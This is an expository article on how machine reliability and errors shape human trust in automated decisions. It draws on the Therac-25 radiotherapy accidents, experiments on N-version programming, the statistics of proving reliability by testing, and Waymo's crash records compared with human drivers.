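# Machine reliability and human trust: how computer errors affect the acceptance of automated decisions

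## Reliability, trust and why early automated systems make errors

An automated decision system is a machine or program whose output settles, or largely settles, what happens in a case. The autopilot that holds an aircraft on its heading is one. So are the software that steers a driverless car and the program that works out whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. All such systems make errors, and people do not always respond in proportion: they may go on following a system that fails often, or abandon one that seldom does. Researchers in ergonomics and human factors, the disciplines that study how people work with machines, have examined this mismatch since the 1980s, as Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Much Trust is Enough?*

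### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is the probability that a system does what the task requires, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of cases. A reliability figure applies only to the task, conditions and period or number of cases it was stated for. If brakes work in 9,999 out of 10,000 stops on dry roads, that does not establish how reliable they are on ice. The figure also depends on a written specification of the task, and a program can meet its specification every time and still do harm if the specification left something out.

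Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system whose errors could harm them. Scholars disagree about whether it is a willingness or an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust in people and machines, call that the most widely used definition but prefer to treat trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

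Reliance means using, following or accepting a system's output, regardless of what people say about trusting it. An operator may trust a controller but still run the plant by hand because switching the controller on takes too long. A claimant may distrust a benefits program but use it because there is no other way to get the benefit. Researchers therefore can't infer trust from the number of users, or reliance from answers to a questionnaire about trust.

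People base their trust in a system on several kinds of information, which Lee and See group into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile, though the evidence for this comes mostly from studies of trust between people.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust above that level, and distrust is trust below it. A person's trust can be about right on average but wrong in particular situations. If a driver trusts a lane-keeping system equally on a clear motorway and in snow, her trust has what Lee and See call low specificity, because it does not change with what the system can do.

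If calibration is the goal, more trust is not always better. Beltrão and colleagues built this idea into a guide for interpreting trust questionnaires, using 711 responses about police facial recognition and 227 about facial payment. They treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. The principle is sound, but their respondents judged hypothetical systems from short videos. Without a measured reliability to compare with the scores, nobody can tell which respondents trusted too much.

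### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two mismatches, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. Disuse is rejecting or neglecting automation that would have helped, for instance after too many false alarms. The table shows reliability and trust as yes or no, but both are matters of degree.

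| | People trust the system | People do not trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is reliable** | Appropriate use: people gain the benefit, and rare errors still do some harm | Disuse: people go on making errors and bearing costs that the system would have spared them |
| **The system is unreliable** | Misuse: errors pass into action, and people step in late or never | Appropriate rejection: people avoid the harm but must do the work themselves |

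Lee and See give cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A mill running slightly worse than it could is much harder to notice than a grounded ship and does not prompt an investigation, so published cases probably overstate how often the problem is too much trust. Experimenters study related tendencies under the names automation bias and algorithm aversion.

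### Where early errors come from

The first source of error is the specification. Somebody has to decide what the system should do in every situation it will meet, and the program still does something in situations nobody foresaw. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) judged that most computer-related accidents came from gaps of this kind, such as omissions and mishandled operating conditions, rather than from coding mistakes, though they gave no count.

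Many systems also derive their rules from past cases. If new cases differ from those, the rules can fail even though they fit the old ones well. For example, a program trained on the claims of salaried workers will have few examples of people whose income changes every month, and testing it on more claims from salaried workers will not reveal this weakness.

Errors also come from faults in the code. Software does not wear out, so these faults are present from the first day and stay until someone removes them. A fault does damage only when a particular combination of inputs and timing makes the faulty code run, which may take years. Testing catches some of these faults, but testers try the conditions they think of, and users later create others, for example by working faster as they gain practice. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concluded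 after the Therac-25 accidents that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment.

A poor interface lets errors through after they occur. If serious and trivial faults produce similar messages, the operator cannot tell them apart, and she will dismiss both if it takes only one keystroke.

Finally, a new system has no record of past incidents that its designers can use to improve it. That record builds up only as the first users have accidents and somebody collects the reports. In the mid-1980s, US rules required manufacturers and importers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries, but did not require hospitals to do so. Leveson and Turner cite a study by Congress's audit office which found that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.

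These causes reinforce one another. Testers seldom test situations that the specification omits, and if the interface hides the resulting failures, nobody records them either.

### One fault in every copy

When a clerk misreads a rule, the error affects her own cases, but a colleague may read the rule correctly and can usually correct the error on appeal. A program with the same misreading applies it to every matching case, in every office that runs a copy, until someone changes the code. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several components, copies or decisions fail together. A second copy of the program can't catch the error because it has the same fault, which limits what redundancy can achieve.

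An overall error rate doesn't show whether errors are random or systematic. If clerks get 1 per cent of claims wrong more or less at random, every claimant runs a small risk, but if one bad rule in a program produces the same error rate, the same kind of claimant loses every time, and running the claim again returns the same answer. The difference is one of degree, since clerks who learn from the same faulty manual also make the same mistakes. Repetition also has an advantage, because engineers can reproduce an error that recurs under known conditions and then remove it from every copy of the program.

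### The Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current because the flattener, a metal cone in the beam's path, absorbed so much of the beam. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the path for each mode. The basic hazard was therefore that the beam would run at X-ray strength while the turntable was not in the X-ray position. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam if this happened. AECL did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and left many of the checks to software,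 which one programmer had developed over several years, partly from older routines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that the computer would select the wrong mode, without justifying the number.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's own description:

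1. After the first entry the program loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. It checked for corrections during that time only while a certain flag was on. A subroutine switched the flag off after its first pass, so the program missed any later correction.
3. The operator's "e" did reach the screen, and a separate task that positioned the turntable.
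4. The turntable could thus stand ready for electrons while the beam settings remained those for X-rays. The program had no check for the mismatch, and the screen showed "beam ready".

The fault could occur only when the operator took eight seconds or less. This operator had become quick through practice. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years without a serious accident.

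The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a low-priority pause. Its display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the radiation had saturated the chambers that measured it. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did, and the beam hit the patient again. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within the month.

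Her keystroke was ordinary practice. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her instruction had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. The operator's manual did not explain the codes, which, according to Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, the company had expected to use only during its own development work. The operators' trust matched their experience of hundreds of harmless pauses, but they could learn almost nothing from that experience about a rare and lethal failure. Leveson lists the confusion of reliability with safety among the causes. The difference between the two also makes the machine hard to place in the table above, because it was reliable when measured by completed treatments, yet its worst failure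 made it unfit to use.

AECL, the maker of the Therac-25, and the hospitals that used it were slow to suspect the machine. In Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985, a patient told the technician that she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was not possible. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL could not reproduce the failure. It blamed a small switch, modified it, and claimed without support that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The machine was still dangerous. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December, the staff even X-rayed her heating pad to look for a cause. AECL told them that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the burns, and the hospital's physicist later said that they believed this partly because of the earlier safety claim.

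Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator and practised the correction until he could type it fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL reproduced the error on its own machine only after he explained how quickly the correction had to be typed. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students' unusual edits had been blowing fuses there for as long as the centre had owned the machine, but the hardware circuits had kept the beam off. This is the strongest evidence in the case that the Therac-25's missing interlocks mattered, because the same fault hurt nobody on a machine that had them.

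Correcting that fault was not enough, because a different error caused another overdose in January 1987, when a second patient in Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. A counter with a maximum value of 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped its check of the turntable. An AECL manager said the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one, but nine months later nobody had installed them. In February, the US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. The final repair plan added hardware protection that worked independently of the software.

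Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, without AECL's development records, and could not establish which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses. They also warn against naming any single cause. The reliance on software for safety that they criticised has continued. Leveson (2017) observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

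### Three questions, three kinds of evidence

Hager's measurements showed what the machine did and under which conditions, which is a matter of reliability, while the operators' testimony showed how far people trusted it. Neither bears on whether a machine has the right to decide. That question hardly arises in radiotherapy, because a doctor prescribes the dose, but it does arise when a program refuses a benefit or chooses a policy. Such a program could be correct in every case and still lack legitimacy, the standing of a rightful decision-maker.

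The first two questions are also hard to answer where there is no ground truth, meaning no agreed correct answer against which to score a decision. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that calibrated trust presupposes such an answer, along with fixed goals and a known set of options. Choosing a radiation dose meets those conditions, but many decisions do not, such as how a city should divide its money between roads and schools. Benk and Sokol argue, without an experiment of their own, that researchers have applied the idea of calibration well beyond the problems it suits. Measuring an error rate for the city's choice would first require someone to decide what counts as an error, and who may decide that is a question of legitimacy.

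## How reliability can be calculated, raised and proved

If people agree on what counts as a failure, engineers can calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts and raise it by adding backup parts and checks. The arithmetic is simple, but its assumptions are much harder to confirm. For the most demanding uses, no feasible amount of testing can confirm the calculated reliability either.

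### Chains of steps

Many tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even if each step works 99 times in 100, a task with 100 steps fails almost two times in three. The formula also assumes that nobody repairs a failure during the task. If a check after each step catches and corrects nine failures in ten, the failure rate per step drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the success rate of the 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

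A task with many steps is more likely to succeed if the steps tend to fail together than if they fail independently. Suppose a server is down on one day in a hundred, every step fails on that day, and nothing fails on any other. Each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and so does the whole 100-step task, because the failures all fall on the same few tasks. But related failures make a design less reliable if it depends on one part working when another has failed.

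### Majority voting

The standard redundant design gives the same job to three units and uses the answer that at least two of them produce. If each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others, exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1−p) and all three with probability p³. The system fails in either case, so its failure probability is the sum, 3p²−2p³. For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, which means the system fails less than a thirtieth as often as a single unit. Voting helps only if p is below 0.5, and above that the majority fails more often than a single unit.

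The mathematician John von Neumann developed the idea in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), allowing for voters that fail too. The whole system's error rate then can't fall below the last voter's, however many units feed into it. He showed that repeated voting can still stop errors from building up through a long computation, as long as each component's error rate stays below a threshold and the components fail independently.

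Independence matters more than the number of units. Suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from a common cause that affects all three, such as the failure of a shared power supply. With p = 0.01, all three fail together with probability 0.001, and each also fails on its own with probability 0.009. Voting reduces the probability of system failure from separate faults to about 0.00024 but doesn't prevent the shared failures, so the total is about 0.0012, roughly four times what it would be under full independence. Two more units would lower it only to about 0.0010, and no number of extra units would take it below 0.001.

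Engineers can make it plausible that physical parts will fail independently by using separate power supplies, housings and shielding. Identical copies of a program don't protect against a coding error, so in the late 1970s researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and a vote among the outputs decides the result. Its cost limited it mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a revival of the method, which came about because language models have made extra versions cheap. Voting among the outputs of AI systems depends on the same assumption of independence.

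### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, doubted that versions of a program would fail independently just because different people wrote them. They reasoned that people solving a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, even if they never meet. They reported their test in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

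Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Two earlier experiments had counted an answer as correct when their programs agreed, which would have hidden any error the programs shared.

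Each program was good on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases, according to the formula Knight and Leveson used. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. The shared faults all involved programs from both universities, so habits that students picked up in the same courses probably don't explain them.

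Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound, but it gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. More than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson could not trace either mistake to the specification.

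Separately written programs can be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some cases are harder than others. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes this explanation from earlier theoretical work. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then has a failure rate of 0.001. If failures were independent, two given programs would fail together once in a million cases, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000. In general, the probability that two programs fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of difficulty across cases, which remains even when the programmers work in isolation.

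### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, rejected the conclusion, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The reply is not a neutral account of the dispute, since Knight and Leveson chose which of their critics' words to quote.

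The critics pointed to their own experiment with the company Honeywell, in which they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied convincingly that this was a count of faults, whereas voting fails when programs fail on the same case. Different faults can make programs fail on the same case, and had done so in Knight and Leveson's own experiment. They also found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA team had tested independence at all.

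The critics also blamed a casual process that relied on class assignments, small programs and only 200 acceptance tests. But the 27 programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, lower than in any UCLA experiment with published rates. Knight and Leveson also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which leaves programmers less room to differ. Stronger evidence came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. It examined 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Both experiments used students and small programs, so they don't show how large the effect is in industry.

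Mark Joseph objected that if the faulty programs give different wrong answers, the voter can detect that something is wrong, and the system has not produced a wrong output. Knight and Leveson countered that a system with no output has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much, because the crew could land without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. In such systems, disagreement is useful even without a majority, but it is much less useful in a system that must keep acting every second.

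In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three voting programs failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 17 times better than the 0.0007 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0000015, an improvement of more than 400 times. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, also found clear evidence of some gain over a single version. An engineer can therefore expect diverse programs to help, but can't calculate how much from the reliability of each one.

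### What a run without failures supports

If the reliability of the parts does not settle the matter, the obvious alternative is to test the whole system. Suppose it comes through n independent trials without a failure, and let f be its true failure rate. The probability of such a clean run is (1−f)ⁿ. To find the largest f that remains credible at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

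1. (1−f)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1−f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small f, ln(1−f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, a system that completes n trials without a failure supports a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such system in twenty would complete n trials without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what was plausible before the test. The Therac-25 in Tyler treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. Even if every treatment had been a fair trial, that record supported only a claim of fewer than about six such accidents per 1,000 patients.

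*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The table also gives the report's figures for injuries and crashes, and the time the same fleet would need for each.

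| What the test is to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
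| The rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles are an unrealistic minimum, because they are enough only if there are no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would have none only one time in twenty. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The required distance also grows as the machine's death rate gets closer to the human rate, and showing a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, though Waymo, which took over the project, has since driven many times that distance.

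The human safety record used for comparison also changes. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A driverless car that was safer than the human drivers of 1994 might therefore not be safer than those of 2013.

Driverless cars can be tested over fewer miles by counting something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, which he estimated would take only about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. This method works if driverless cars have the same mix of minor and severe crashes as human drivers. If they avoid scrapes in car parks but sometimes fail to see a lorry across the road, they could have a very low crash rate without having a low death rate. Crash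 counts are good early evidence, but deaths still need to be counted.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

Road deaths are common compared with the failures that aviation tries to prevent. The usual requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

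In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991, expanded into a journal article in 1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight before they saw it fail. With a single unit, the wait would average more than a million years. With 10,000 units it would be 114 years, and cost seldom allows testing more than ten.

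Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement does little to prove very high reliability. The faults that cause frequent failures are usually found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it achieves less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to below 0.1 per cent after five repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 17 repairs to reach one failure in a billion hours, even if it received only one input a minute. Finding the last fault alone would take about 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed.

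Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. For someone who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀+t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours already completed without failure. Better statistical methods would not change this much, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

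### Replies and partial remedies

Engineers can usually draw on knowledge from earlier projects to replace some of the testing, but how much depends on the record of those projects. If a development method has succeeded on all of n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success on the next is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes out of ten, this is about 92 per cent, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the method will not succeed on the next project. Littlewood and Strigini add that even this figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

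In a formal proof, a mathematician or a program shows that the code satisfies its specification for every possible input, including those that no tester would try. But a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, so engineers still need statistics. If the specification left out what happens when an operator corrects an entry within eight seconds, the proof would not cover it. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that the tools for proof had improved but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, an engineer can't say how much confidence a proof deserves.

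They were more positive about simulation. Cheap, fast computers now let engineers run a program through far more cases than was possible in 1993, so the number of trials is less often the obstacle. The decisive doubts are then whether the simulated world matches the real one and whether some mechanism can mark every answer right or wrong. If a billion simulated trials share one mistaken assumption about braking in the rain, they can all succeed and engineers still won't know how the car behaves in the rain.

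Conservative Bayesian methods combine test results with a limited prior belief, and assume the worst about everything else. Take an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a program contains no fault at all, and has no view on how often it would fail if it did. Call that unknown failure rate q. After n clean trials, the expected probability of failure on the next one is

0.1 × q(1−q)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1−q)ⁿ].

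The worst value of q is close to 1/n, because a much larger q would probably have caused failures in the tests and a much smaller one would do little harm. At that value the estimated probability of failure is about 0.04/n, or four in a million after 10,000 clean trials. An assessor who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would get about 1/n, or 100 in a million. The 25-fold gain comes explicitly from the initial 90 per cent confidence that the system is perfect. If the assessor can justify only 50 per cent, the estimate rises to about 0.28/n. A single failure in testing would show that the system is not perfect.

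Combining these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that the combination still fell well short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours. They maintained this conclusion in 2011 but objected to readers' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit. The reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, which may be anything from a nuclear shutdown program with few lines of code to a vast air traffic control network.

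Regulators have dealt with the gap in two ways. Aviation software guidelines require good development practice but set no numerical target for software errors, because their drafters found no method that could verify one. *Design for validation* records that an official of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, conceded that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry instead limited how reliable designers could assume software to be. Designers could never assume that it would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection against the remaining failures. The nuclear approach is easier to defend because it limits the claim to something engineers can check, but it requires a second safeguard that fails for different reasons.

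### Assumptions that need checking for each system

The formulas are correct, but they apply to a particular system only if its behavior meets their assumptions. Independence is the hardest assumption to confirm, because the evidence against it is joint failures, which are rare. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who ran the pair for a century, which is less than 900,000 hours, would probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs fail independently and claim a joint failure rate about a thousand times lower than the true one.

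The rule of three also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trials. A company that drives 275 million miles but updates its software every month has many short records of slightly different programs, rather than one long record. The earlier miles are still some evidence of reliability if the change is small and its effects are well understood. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm such a fault could do. To be confident in a repair from testing alone, engineers would have to build up the failure-free record again.

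Finally, the trials have to include the same kinds of cases as real use, in the same proportions. If a benefits program handles 10,000 claims from salaried workers, those claims may count for little more than one trial, because the program applies the same rules to nearly the same inputs. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavier load than it will carry in use and infer that it will bear the lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini found no equivalent for software, and no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a prediction for another.

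## Road and flight records of automated vehicles and aircraft

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest published record of automated driving in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Operators must report crashes to the federal government, but only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

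### Waymo's own figures

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, on surface streets only. It counts crashes in which something touched one of its cars in traffic, regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
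| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company's researchers build the human benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police records of crashes in the counties where the cars run, and official estimates of the miles people drive there, leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's record consists of its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the lower figure would be unfair to the fleet.
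3. They raise the injury rate because people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police.
4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.

Even without the third step, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo does not apply this correction to the other outcomes, and the omission probably favours the human drivers. It also does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

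The figure for serious injury or death rests on only about three crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and Waymo reports 55 fewer. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the human benchmark, so chance is unlikely to explain the advantage, but its exact size is uncertain.

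Waymo staff had earlier published a similar comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). They did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types. Peer review checks the method, but the mileage and crash reports still came from the company.

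### The IIHS study

In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by removing those that only a driverless car company would report, rather than estimating those that people don't report. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents under manual control and events too trivial to be crashes, which left 736. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

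Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

Such judgements are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 203 crashes. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 incidents involving driverless Waymos as too minor. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if at least 139 of these, or 45 per cent, were in fact police matters. Police involvement appears in the federal records for 16 per cent of all the incidents they rejected. Adding back that share of the 308 would still leave Waymo's rate 44 per cent below the human one.

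Austin was the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, by 3 per cent. That result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have averaged 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo would have done 48 per cent better than human drivers. The company has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark.

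A more serious difficulty is that the San Francisco estimates conflict. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers have, while the IIHS rates imply 76 per cent fewer. Most of the disagreement comes from the human crash rate, which Waymo puts at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put at 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and has no correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself during those years, so the IIHS figure probably understates the human crash rate for comparable driving. Still, two careful estimates of that rate differ by a factor of five, so any single percentage warrants caution.

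The three analyses also use overlapping mileage. IIHS took its mileage from the company's 2025 study, and the 271.3 million miles include that study's miles. The agreement among the analyses is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one method, but they are not three separate trials.

All three use the average human driver as the benchmark, and that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a fleet safe. According to an insurance study done in collaboration with Waymo, the newness of the company's cars explains little of the difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

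### What the mileage can show about deaths

Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025, a fast-moving car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco and killed a passenger in one of them. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that an empty Waymo was among the six vehicles hit. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. The rider fell into the road and was struck by a passing car, which drove on. This account comes from Waymo's own crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Neither account suggests that the Waymo was to blame, but both crashes belong in the comparison with human drivers because the human rate also includes vehicles whose drivers did nothing wrong.

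The IIHS data contain 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet without a fatal crash would need to drive about 136 million miles to show at 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. (Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles used a different measure, the national number of deaths per mile.) Waymo's cars have driven twice the 136 million miles, but the two fatal crashes raise the rule's multiplier from 3 to 6.3 and the required distance to about 286 million miles. A third fatal crash would raise it to about 350 million.

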